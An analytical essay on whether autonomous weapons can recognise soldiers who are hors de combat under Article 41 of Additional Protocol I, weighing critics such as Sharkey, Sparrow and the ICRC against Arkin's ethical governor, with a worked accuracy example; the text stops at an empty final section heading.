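# The hors de combat recognition problem for autonomous weapons

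## Whom the law protects, and what a weapon would have to detect

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, forbids attacks on fighters who are *hors de combat*, French for "out of combat". The term covers people who have surrendered, people who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, and people in the enemy's power. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. If a unit launches an AWS at a group of enemy soldiers, by the time it arrives one of them may have dropped his rifle and another may be lying wounded. The law protects both men, but there may be no one on the attacking side watching them when the weapon strikes.

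Critics conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. Some defenders answer that the duty to spare soldiers who are hors de combat falls on the commander who launches the weapon. Both positions depend on whom the law protects and how an attacker is supposed to recognize them.

### Article 41 and the rules around it

The main treaty rule is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. It prohibits aiming an attack at anyone who is hors de combat, and it applies both when the person "is recognized" as such and when the person, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. Any one of three grounds is enough:

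- the person is in the power of an adverse party;
- the person clearly expresses an intention to surrender;
- the person is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness, and therefore incapable of self-defence.

In all three cases, the person must also abstain from any hostile act and not try to escape. A soldier with a shattered leg who keeps firing therefore remains a lawful target. Article 41 prohibits aiming at the people it covers, but an enemy strike on a tank may still lawfully kill a wounded man beside it. The legal scholar Michael Cottier, in a commentary excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, describes the rule as filling a gap, because a soldier who lays down his arms does not become a prisoner of war until the enemy actually has him.

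Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (2021) that the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 make the protection partly objective, so it can hold even when the attacker fails to notice that a person is hors de combat. Criminal liability is narrower, because under Article 85 of the Protocol, attacking such a person is a grave breach, and so a war crime, only if the attacker knows that the person is hors de combat. An attack can therefore violate Article 41 without anyone having committed that crime. This could easily happen with autonomous weapons, since the person who launched the weapon may learn of a surrender only afterwards, if at all.

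But the phrase "in the circumstances" makes the duty depend on the situation. In *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, Buchan (2018) interprets the standard as what a reasonable combatant in the same situation would have noticed. Soldiers attacking at speed and at night may not have to spot a raised hand. A commander who has the enemy pinned down and has night-vision goggles or good binoculars within reach may have to use them before firing. Buchan's hardest example comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when American tanks fitted with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had sought to surrender. The US defended the conduct in its official report, arguing that an offer of surrender must come when the other side can receive it and act on it. Article 41 does not settle how to apply this standard to a machine. The test could be what a soldier in the weapon's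 place would have seen, what the weapon's own sensors could register, or what the commander could foresee at launch, and the three answers may differ.

The rule also binds states outside the Protocol, including the United States. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes IHL, lists it as Rule 47 in its study of customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states and binds them without a treaty. Rule 47 applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. Its three grounds are nearly the same as Article 41's, with shipwreck added to the causes of incapacity, but it covers persons "recognized as" hors de combat and omits Article 41's phrase "should be recognized". Buchan nevertheless treats reasonableness as the general test under IHL.

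Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. It concerns how a force fights, while Article 41 concerns the individual target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that using anti-personnel AWS, which target people directly, may breach Article 40, "depending on the circumstances and manner of use", if the weapons cannot recognise surrender or incapacity and hold back. The ICRC sees the greatest risk in swarms, where many strikes could fall on people who were already out of the fight.

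Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them. If a target turns out not to be military, or to have special protection, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Most of the article concerns civilians, but the duty to check for any prohibition in the Protocol also covers people protected by Article 41. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. The ICRC adds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack.

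### No agreed sign of surrender

Article 41 requires a clear expression of intent to surrender but does not list what counts. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol gives examples. A soldier may lay down his arms and raise his hands, or cease fire, wave a white flag and come out of a shelter with his hands up. A soldier taken by surprise may simply raise his arms while still carrying a weapon. After reviewing military manuals, Buchan finds wide agreement that laying down weapons and raising hands amounts to surrender.

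States disagree on what the white flag means. The manuals of Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender. In American doctrine it signals only a wish to negotiate, and the Canadian and Ivorian manuals likewise warn that it need not mean surrender. The British manual defines the flag as only a request to communicate, but adds that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it during an action. Buchan concludes that the flag is not a legally recognised sign of surrender, and the ICRC's AWS paper cites his survey as evidence of the disagreement between states.

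The disagreement matters in practice. At Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands war, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and enemy fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. On one account, one group of Argentines was surrendering while another, perhaps unaware of the flag, was not. Misunderstanding could also arise if an autonomous weapon programmed on the American reading met a soldier whose army had taught him the Belgian one. A cautious designer could have the weapon hold fire at any white flag, and there is some legal reason to do so, since under the Ivorian manual the flag also protects those who come to negotiate. But an enemy could exploit that restraint. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by feigning surrender or incapacity, a form of what the law calls perfidy, but the prohibition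 does not help a sensor distinguish genuine surrenders from feigned ones.

Retreat does not count as surrender. The United States defended its attacks on withdrawing Iraqi troops in 1991 by arguing that a retreating force can regroup and counterattack, and the ICRC also accepts that such attacks are lawful. Surrendering to an aircraft is possible but difficult. In American military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew reported that two Iraqi insurgents had got out of their truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to aircraft, and the crew killed both men. Buchan considers the advice wrong because the law requires a clear offer of surrender but does not require the attacker to be on the ground.

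Someone who surrenders must also keep submitting. Buchan finds that states read "hostile act" broadly, so refusing a captor's reasonable order to kneel or stand still can forfeit protection. During the Falklands war, the head of the British army's legal services advised that troops still under fire from other enemy positions could stay where they were and order surrendering men to come forward, as long as this did not expose them to crossfire. This part of the law presupposes an attacker who can give orders and see whether people obey them. Many weapons, autonomous or not, cannot do either.

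### From activation to strike

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure physical quantities such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight or sound. Software or a simpler mechanism compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature of a type of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. This process does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, along with certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The ICRC says armed forces today typically use these systems against objects such as missiles, radars and warships.

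The user therefore chooses a profile, an area and a period of operation, and generally does not know which person or object will set off the weapon, or exactly when. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by such a weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal assessment before the weapon starts selecting targets. On this view, a soldier who surrenders between launch and strike surrenders during the attack, so the duty to cancel under Article 57 is directly relevant.

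When the intended targets are people, the profile has to work through stand-ins. Maya Brehm, in a 2019 policy note for Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, calls these proxy indicators: contours, features or gestures that represent a human being to the system. For a weapon to apply Article 41 by itself, its indicators would have to capture roughly the following:

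- For surrender, it would have to detect raised hands, a discarded weapon, a flag or a shouted offer, and tell each from movements that resemble it. The ICRC's example is a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands, whose movements could look to the sensors like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The presence of a rifle does not settle the matter, since a surprised soldier can surrender with one still on him.
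- For incapacity, it would have to establish that a person cannot defend himself. A man lying still may be unconscious, taking cover, aiming or asleep, and sleeping soldiers have no protection. The wounded do not always lie still either: some gesture incoherently from pain, and some move towards the enemy line in search of medical care.
- For enemy power, it would have to establish that the attacker's own side already controls the person. A captive under guard may look the same as he did an hour earlier, so the evidence lies in who is around him and who holds the ground.
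- For the proviso, it would have to keep observing. A wounded man crawling away may be looking for help or trying to escape, and the 1987 commentary counts attempts to communicate with one's own side as hostile acts.

Writers disagree about how hard this is. Kryńska (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Rule of Surrender*, thinks that detecting the act of surrender is within reach, and notes that smartphones can already tell faces apart. That comparison understates the difficulty, since a phone checks the face of a willing user at arm's length. She sees the white flag as a greater obstacle, because a weapon could recognise the flag without being able to determine its meaning. If the flag signalled a wish to negotiate, she argues, a human commander would have to take part. Article 36 is more doubtful overall. On Brehm's account, even detecting a firearm together with the person's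 clothing, gestures, height and location would not be enough to make someone a valid target, because the legal categories require judgement about the particular situation.

A target profile specifies what triggers a strike, so protection has to be written into it as exceptions, but the ways people surrender or collapse cannot all be listed. According to the ICRC, a person's status can also change within seconds.

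### How far "in the power" extends

So far "in the power of an adverse party" has meant something close to captivity. Umbrello and Wood argue for a much wider reading, with large consequences for autonomous weapons. They imagine a Coalition tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that comes upon an Iraqi platoon in open desert. The Iraqis have rifles, but no weapon that could harm a tank and no radio to call for help. They are healthy and have not offered to surrender. Umbrello and Wood argue that they are still hors de combat, because they can do nothing to affect the tanks or their mission. In their view, the crews may pass the Iraqis by, disarm them or capture them, but may not kill them unless they refuse an order to disarm.

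The obvious objection is that armies attack defenceless troops all the time. An artillery barrage is meant to hit people who cannot hit back, and nobody thinks that makes it unlawful. Umbrello and Wood respond by separating "defenceless" from "powerless". If Coalition infantry were beside the tanks, the Iraqis would be at least as outmatched as before, but they could now kill someone, so they would be back in combat. This distinction accounts for close air support, where the people under attack threaten troops on the ground, but not for an attack on a train carrying tanks and crews far behind the front. Everyone accepts that the train is a lawful target, although it threatens nobody yet. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct response to that case. They observe instead that the law is already inconsistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep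 in barracks. The law does treat those soldiers differently, but that is weak evidence for extending protection as far as they propose.

The practice Buchan collects also counts against Umbrello and Wood's wider reading. He finds no general duty under IHL to offer an enemy the chance to surrender before attacking, even if that enemy is hopelessly outgunned. The Protocol's one express exception, in Article 42, is for people who have parachuted from an aircraft in distress and landed in enemy territory. Buchan argues that combatants must act to show they have left the fight, so being overmatched is not enough. Umbrello and Wood do not insist that the platoon counts as hors de combat, and they accept that reasonable people will disagree. Their reading is better understood as a proposal for what the law should require than as a description of what states now accept.

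If states did accept it, more soldiers would be legally protected as machines improved. Riflemen can threaten a lightly armoured drone but not a heavily armoured assault platform, so the same platoon could be a lawful target for one and protected from the other. Umbrello and Wood apply the idea to an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, on its way to kill an insurgent leader. It passes over a company of heavily armed fighters in the hills, who are arguably hors de combat because they cannot harm it. If the drone were instead escorting a team of Navy SEALs along the road below, the fighters would be lawful targets. A camera would record the same picture of the fighters in both cases, so to apply the rule, the weapon would also need information about the mission and the position of its own side's troops. For this reason, Umbrello and Wood want commanders to be able to change its targeting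 rules during an operation.

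## The case that autonomous weapons cannot recognise who is protected

Even on the narrower reading of Article 41 that states now accept, a weapon left to itself would have to notice a surrender or a disabling wound and hold its fire. Critics argue that it cannot do this reliably. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law forbids aiming an attack at anyone who is hors de combat, and a fighter can enter that state at any moment during an attack.
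2. To tell whether this has happened, an attacker must judge context and intention as well as detect bodies and objects.
3. An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, and cannot make that judgement reliably.
4. The person who activates the weapon cannot make it either, because that person does not know who will trigger a strike, or when.
5. In almost any realistic battle, using autonomous weapons against people therefore carries a serious risk of killing people the law protects.

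Conclusion: states should prohibit anti-personnel AWS.

No single critic defends every step in this form. A roboticist and a philosopher first made the claims about machines, and the later claim about the user comes mainly from the ICRC.

### Early statements put civilians first

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, then a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, called for a ban on lethal targeting by free-ranging robots. He argued that robots lacked three things they would need to attack only lawful targets.

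Sharkey argued that robots lacked adequate sensing. Cameras, infrared sensors, sonar and lasers might show that something was a human, he wrote, but "could not tell us much else". He was discussing wounded and surrendering combatants as well as civilians. Programmers also had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, because Additional Protocol I defines civilians negatively, as people who are not combatants. Robots lacked battlefield awareness and common sense too. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, though he conceded in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind.

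The argument about definitions concerns civilians and applies less neatly to people who are hors de combat, whom Article 41 defines positively, by three grounds. The difficulty is in specifying those grounds, because no list of movements covers every way of clearly expressing surrender or being incapable of self-defence. Machine learning has also weakened Sharkey's premise, since engineers can now train a system on examples without writing out a definition. They would still need examples that cover the ways people surrender and collapse in battle.

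*Losing Humanity*, published in 2012 by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, likewise states that its primary concern is protecting civilians. It discusses hors de combat status briefly, in a passage on military necessity. In its example, a sentry robot has shot an intruder once, leaving him on the ground. The blast may merely have knocked him over, or he may be faking an injury. He may also be slightly wounded and easy to detain, or too badly hurt to threaten anyone. The robot might shoot him again unnecessarily. The example is useful because it concerns incapacity, which later writers discuss much less than surrender.

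The report's general explanation of why machines would fail is less convincing. It argues that telling combatants from civilians often requires reading intentions, and that a system without emotions cannot predict the emotions or actions of others. But a system could learn which movements usually precede an attack without feeling anything. Whether it learns this well enough would need to be tested.

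Human Rights Watch still holds the same view, in slightly more guarded terms. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) acknowledges that developers are working on technology to approximate human assessments of threat, but considers it unlikely that an autonomous weapon could ever interpret contextual information about people as accurately as a person does. The paper's discussion of armed conflict again centres on telling combatants from civilians. The organisation's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) repeats that these weapons cannot understand "subtle clues signaling human intentions". In September 2026 Human Rights Watch told states meeting in Geneva that prohibitions should cover systems that target people (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

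Human Rights Watch also objects that a machine which selects people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data points and violates their dignity. It says this objection would remain even if the technical problems were solved. Someone who rejects the dignity argument has to decide whether the recognition problem alone justifies a ban.

### From a raised hand to a genuine surrender

The most detailed analysis of surrender is *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, by Sparrow (2015), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. He assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can already tell military from civilian objects in some settings, but they would still have to spare enemies who surrender. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, since people can, but he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

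The weapon must first detect what a person is doing. Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that rule. To spare him, the weapon has to recognise that he has let go of the rifle, left cover and put up his hands, possibly through smoke or in poor light.

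The weapon must then read the posture in context, because the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and gets on top of the vehicle or stands beside it. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while the crew comes out on deck. Aircraft in flight have no widely agreed way to surrender. Sparrow thinks machines might well learn to recognise surrendering tanks and submarines, but he expects the most trouble with infantry and irregular fighters in cities or jungle, where anti-personnel weapons would be most useful.

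Sparrow argues that recognising surrender is ultimately a matter of recognising intentions, because the two sides may not share the same conventions. The surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under enemy control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. Surrender is what philosophers of language call a performative act, one that changes the situation simply by being performed, as a promise does. Under the right conditions, a soldier surrenders by signalling surrender, and he stops being a lawful target at that moment.

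This may overstate what a weapon needs. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and an expression can be observed. When a soldier stands in the open with empty hands raised, an attacker can comply with the law by responding to what he sees, without inferring the soldier's intention. The attacker has to infer intention when the sign is unclear, the sides use different signs, or he suspects a trick.

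Suspicion of tricks makes the problem harder. Feigning surrender to attack is perfidy, and Sparrow notes that soldiers may sometimes lawfully fire on people who appear to be surrendering if they reasonably conclude that the surrender is false. He imagines a unit that signals surrender to an autonomous weapon and opens fire as soon as the weapon breaks off its attack. The weapon could probably recognise that as perfidy. But suppose the same unit signals surrender again an hour later. Sparrow argues that an attacker could lawfully fire on the unit only if extremely confident that the first signal was a deliberate deception and that the soldiers still intend to deceive. The soldiers may have misunderstood each other the first time, or changed their minds since.

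A designer could avoid these judgements by making the weapon hold fire at every apparent surrender. Sparrow objects that the enemy would soon learn to exploit this. Soldiers would put up their hands whenever they could not escape the weapon, and resume fighting once it had moved on. Unless the weapon recorded or transmitted what happened, they might go unpunished. If the weapon instead required stronger evidence of surrender before holding fire, it would kill more people who were sincerely giving up. Better sensors would help distinguish raised hands from other movements, but a soldier faking surrender may look identical to a sincere one.

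An autonomous weapon will probably have no means of taking prisoners, so a soldier can surrender to it knowing that he will stay free. If no enemy troops are near enough to capture him, Sparrow thinks the soldier would even be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. He fears that armies aware of this would come to treat every surrender to a machine as perfidious, which he calls "disastrous". Soldiers honour surrender partly because they expect it to be genuine, so the danger would then extend beyond individual errors.

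A false surrender does less harm, though, when it deceives an unaccompanied drone. Infantry who trust one may die, while the drone's owner loses only a drone or an opportunity. An army could accept that loss and program its weapons to hold fire when a surrender might be genuine, at least where none of its own troops are exposed. Sparrow has shown that a weapon which always honours the surrender signal would be less useful militarily, which gives armies a motive not to build one, but he has not shown that it would be unlawful.

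### What the user cannot know at activation

The ICRC treats activation as the last point at which a human can assess legality. It therefore holds that the user must be satisfied by then that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, whoever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The user must also allow for any change in circumstances that they could reasonably foresee.

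That is manageable when targets keep the same legal status. An enemy tank or warship is likely to remain a lawful target between activation and strike, so a user can assess it in advance. A soldier, however, may become protected within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a man laying down a rifle, whose movements may look to a sensor much like preparations to fire. The user cannot predict whether the person who triggers the weapon will be fighting or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, and it recommends prohibiting that use.

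This argument depends on the empirical claim that a weapon cannot reliably detect surrender and incapacity at the moment of striking, though it does not require machines to be worse than soldiers at any particular task. If a weapon could detect them reliably, the user could take that into account at activation, just as a user can take account of how accurately a missile steers. The ICRC argues that a generalised target profile is unlikely to cover the open-ended range of signals that a person is protected, and that only humans can reliably assess context. It cites Sparrow on the risk of misidentifying surrender, but his conclusion, written a decade before the ICRC's paper, was more tentative. He thought that machines might remain unable to recognise surrender reliably for several more years, at least in certain settings. The ICRC gives a strong legal reason why the user needs reliable recognition,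 but it does not measure how far machines fall short of it.

### Does an unreceptive weapon deny quarter?

Some critics argue that a weapon unable to recognise surrender violates the ban on denying quarter. They reason that if soldiers under attack cannot make the weapon stop, whoever launched it has in effect ordered that nobody be spared. The ICRC cites the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu for the view that deploying lethal autonomous weapons that cannot identify and spare such people would be contrary to the prohibition.

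Sparrow considers this objection for weapons that roam or loiter for long periods and choose among targets their users have never seen. The person who launches one need not want the enemy to die without a chance to surrender, and may sincerely wish the weapon were better at recognising surrender. Sparrow thinks the most one can say is that this person uses a means of warfare that "fails to safeguard the opportunity to surrender". Whether that breaches the prohibition depends on whether it requires armies to preserve a real opportunity to surrender or only to refrain from deliberately refusing one. Sparrow does not choose between these readings.

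The narrow reading fits the law better. Article 40 is aimed at a policy of leaving no survivors, not merely at a weapon's limitations. Attackers have no general duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they strike, as Buchan found and Sparrow notes. Sparrow also observes that anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines cannot recognise surrender, yet IHL does not prohibit them. If the inability to receive a surrender alone amounted to denial of quarter, these mines would be unlawful too.

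But an intention to deny quarter does not require a written order. Suppose a commander sends a large swarm to strike every person in a trench system, knowing that many will try to surrender after the first explosions and that the swarm will kill them anyway. It would be hard to deny that the commander was fighting on the basis that there should be no survivors. This is close to the ICRC's position on swarms. Read this way, the rule prohibits certain operations with anti-personnel AWS, but it does not support the claim that every use of such a weapon denies quarter.

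### What machines can detect now

Some of the technical claims from 2012 and 2015 are now out of date. Sparrow wrote that even the most sophisticated computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving system in natural light and varied surroundings. Software now routinely finds people in live video and tracks the position of their limbs. Human Rights Watch itself notes that companies market systems they say can identify weapons in a video feed, though it doubts that such systems can correctly interpret tone of voice or facial expressions.

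Public scores exist for injury detection. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the Triage Challenge, a competition meant to help medics sort casualties when there are too many to treat at once. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* describes a systems competition in which teams must detect physiological signs of injury from a distance, using sensors on autonomous machines. The first event took place in Perry, Georgia, in September 2024, and the scenarios became more complex each year.

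In the 2025 event, DARPA gave teams points for each component of an injury they identified correctly and deducted points for wrong submissions. Each team's result was the sum of two runs, in scenarios called C130 Attack and Night Ambush. The winning team, DART, scored 728 points, with 536 in one run and 192 in the other. RoboScout came second with 630. Coordinated Robotics came third with 546, split almost evenly between the runs (267 and 279), while UAS-DTU scored 109 in one and 278 in the other. One of the nine teams scored nothing. These points are not accuracy rates, so they do not measure what proportion of injuries the machines missed. But some teams scored far higher in one run than in the other, and that inconsistency would worry a commander who had to predict a weapon's behaviour before launching it.

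The final goes further, with separate tests for finding casualties, making a quick initial assessment, evaluating trauma in detail and capturing vital signs, plus an exercise in which machines work alongside medics, according to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*. eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* gives November 2026 as the scheduled date for the final.

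Sharkey's claim that sensors can reveal little beyond the presence of a human is therefore out of date. But triage is easier than the recognition Article 41 requires. Finding a wound does not show whether the wounded man can still defend himself. A triage robot can also come closer and look again, and casualties generally want it to find their injuries. If it reports a wound that isn't there, a medic loses time, whereas a weapon that misses a real wound may kill someone who was protected.

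There is much less evidence on surrender. *Losing Humanity* includes a 2007 press photograph of a South Korean sentry robot, the SGR-1, in a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier", so at least one developer had staged such an encounter by then. The caption does not report how the robot performed. Human Rights Watch describes a set-up for the border with North Korea in which the robot detected people by heat and motion, and human soldiers then communicated with the person and decided whether to fire.

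That photograph is not a measurement, and the DARPA scores cover only injury. Sparrow and the ICRC argue from the nature of the task and give no figures for how often a machine misses a genuine surrender or mistakes another movement for one. A useful test would film people surrendering in many ways, along with people reloading, taking cover or pretending to surrender, from the heights and angles at which real weapons operate. It would also need human operators to judge the same footage. Premise 3 is plausible for confused infantry combat, but without such results nobody can say how far machines fall short.

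### A surrender to a drone near Bakhmut

People have already surrendered to machines with a human at the controls. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May 2023 a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, was in a trench near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut while Ukrainian drones attacked it. He pleaded with one of the drones by gesture, and its crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender. He followed it under fire to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took him prisoner.

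The crew saw only a man moving his hands. They had to infer that he was addressing them, and that he was offering to surrender rather than only pleading for his life, since a soldier may want an attack to stop and still intend to fight afterwards. They also had to consider whether he was playing for time. The note resolved much of this uncertainty because it gave him an instruction and let them watch whether he obeyed. As he walked, they had to keep judging whether he was complying or approaching to attack, and whether the fire around him had anything to do with his intentions.

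The camera on a small drone was good enough for this exchange. The crew also had time to hesitate, a way to reply, and troops who could take a prisoner. A munition that destroys itself on impact usually has none of these. An autonomous drone with the same equipment might manage part of the exchange, because dropping a prepared note and tracking whether a man follows are simpler than understanding his first gesture.

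## The case that the problem does not rule the weapons out

Soldiers do not always take the care that the drone crew near Bakhmut took with a man who could only gesture at them. They sometimes kill enemies who are surrendering or wounded, so one reply to the critics is that a machine that did this less often would be an improvement. Another reply is that the law does not require a weapon to be able to recognise surrender, as long as the person who launches it uses it only where that inability will not lead to unlawful attacks. The first reply fails if machines turn out to be worse than soldiers at recognising such people, but the legal reply could still hold.

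### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known advocate of the comparison is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who did research on the subject for the US Army. He wrote that battlefield robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of", a claim that Sharkey quotes and attacks. Trabucco and Heller summarise Arkin's reasons in *Beyond the Ban*. The most relevant is that a robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire and keep watching a man on the ground, even if the delay gets it destroyed. It also feels no fear, anger or exhaustion.

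Arkin adds that machines are free of "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to fit new information to what one already expects. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacker. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. A soldier who expects a trick may likewise see one when a man bends down to put his rifle on the ground.

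Arkin proposed to build restraint into the machine with what he called an ethical governor, software that sits between a proposed strike and the weapon. It works in three steps:

1. It checks the strike against a list of prohibitions, and blocks it if any applies. A rule against attacking people who have surrendered would belong here.
2. It checks for an obligation. The absence of a prohibition is not enough, because the robot's orders must also require the strike.
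3. It checks proportionality, weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target.

Suppose a man has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. If the robot's perception software labels him "surrendering", the governor stops at the first step. If the software labels him "armed enemy", the governor finds no prohibition, finds an order to attack armed enemies, finds no civilians nearby and lets the robot fire. The robot then kills him even though every step worked as designed.

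Sharkey's main reply was that the governor was a "back-end system" that relied entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. It had no sensors of its own and could not tell a baby from a wounded soldier. He was equally critical of a feature Arkin called guilt, a single number that rises when human input reveals a violation. Once the number passes a threshold, the weapon stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat. It might limit the damage from a faulty weapon, but only after the weapon had killed people and somebody had noticed.

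Perception software has improved a great deal since 2012, but the governor still depends on it. Arkin's design is a plausible way to make a machine follow Article 41 once it has the facts about a person. Critics mainly doubt whether the machine can get those facts.

### What is known about soldiers' mistakes

Arkin supported his low opinion of soldiers with a report from the US Surgeon General's Office on the battlefield ethics of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Sharkey accepts that some soldiers behave badly, but replies that a robot would not necessarily behave better. He would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning breaks down, and on training and monitoring them. Evidence about ethics mostly concerns whether soldiers are willing to follow the rules, and provides little information about how often they fail to notice a surrender. A machine that always followed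 its rules could also fail to notice one.

Trabucco and Heller offer more relevant evidence, because it concerns mistakes. They cite an estimate that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles the Americans lost. They also describe an experiment in which people holding a gun became more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In one Afghan incident, American soldiers mistook women cutting grass for male fighters and their sickles for guns, and killed one woman and injured four.

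None of these figures counts people who were surrendering or incapacitated. They show that soldiers under stress often misjudge what they see, so soldiers probably miss surrenders too, but the figures do not give an error rate to compare with a machine's.

The evidence about machines is no better. Trabucco and Heller cite a commercial security system that identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy as people walk through a doorway or turnstile, where conditions are much easier than in a smoke-filled trench. On surrender, they argue that a weapon only has to recognise actions such as raising a white flag or throwing up one's hands, and that machines will eventually manage this if they cannot already. But armies disagree about what a white flag means, which makes it a poor example. Trabucco and Heller call their own analysis "impressionistic" and mainly want research that would list the mental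 tasks each legal rule requires, measure soldiers and machines on each task, and estimate how far either could improve.

*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) addresses the harder problem of feigned surrender. Heller argues that soldiers who suspect a trick must still honour the surrender until the person's actions show that it was false, for example when he reaches for the rifle he put down. Sparrow, by contrast, would sometimes let soldiers fire if they reasonably conclude that the surrender is a trick. If Heller is right, a weapon has to keep watching what the person does but does not have to read hidden intentions. Heller also points out that feigned surrender would have died out long ago if human soldiers could reliably detect it. He concedes that there is no obvious way to compare how well people and machines detect it.

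### Three standards of reliability

Arkin's argument takes the conduct of actual soldiers as the yardstick. Sparrow sets out three standards that one might apply instead of assuming that one:

- **Actual soldiers.** A machine is reliable if it recognises surrender about as well as soldiers do in the field, including the careless ones.
- **Reasonable expectation.** A machine must do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered.
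- **Near perfection.** A machine must almost never attack someone who has surrendered.

Sparrow thinks people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept the standard that actual soldiers meet, because a machine that meets it makes war no worse. People who think combatants owe duties to each individual enemy should insist on at least the reasonable expectation standard, since a surrendering soldier is owed no less when the attacker sends a robot. The argument for requiring near perfection is that a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked at all, and human limits don't excuse a machine that may not share them. Sparrow does not choose between the three standards.

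In a hypothetical example, 2,000 people match a weapon's target profile, of whom 100 are hors de combat and 1,900 are still fighting. The weapon's recognition software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It therefore spares 95 of the people who are hors de combat and attacks the other 5. It also mistakenly spares 95 active fighters, so half of the 190 people it classes as protected are still fighting.

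When active fighters outnumber protected people by nineteen to one, software that is 95% accurate mistakes as many fighters for protected people as it correctly identifies protected people. A commander who finds that half the people the weapon spares go on fighting will be tempted to make it less cautious.

If 800 of the 2,000 are hors de combat, as might happen when an army is collapsing or a position has already been heavily bombarded, the same software attacks 40 protected people. The comparison is with soldiers who recognise 90% of the people who are hors de combat.

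| | 100 of 2,000 hors de combat | 800 of 2,000 hors de combat |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people the machine attacks | 5 | 40 |
| Protected people the soldiers attack | 10 | 80 |
| Active fighters the machine spares | 95 | 60 |

The machine meets the standard of actual soldiers in both settings, because it attacks half as many protected people as they do, but it falls short of near perfection in both. It is not yet clear whether it meets the reasonable expectation standard, because the 90% figure measures how often soldiers recognise protected people now, not how often they would if they took proper care. If careful soldiers would recognise 97%, they would attack 3 and 24 protected people in the two settings, and the machine would fail because it attacks more.

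The reasonable expectation standard fits the law best, because the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 also refer to what an attacker ought to notice. Schmitt and Thurnher reject a standard of near perfection, arguing that autonomous weapons may not be held to a higher standard than human-operated ones and that the test for both is reasonableness. That test also counts against Arkin, because soldiers who carelessly shoot people with their hands up are breaking the law, so matching their record would not make a machine lawful.

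The example also shows why an accuracy figure alone is not enough to judge whether a weapon is fit for use. With the same software, about one strike in 360 hits a protected person in the first setting and about one in 30 in the second. The number of attacks matters too. If cheap drones led an army to attack three times as many people, a machine with half the soldiers' error rate would still kill more protected people than the soldiers it replaced would have.

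### The duty of the person who launches the weapon

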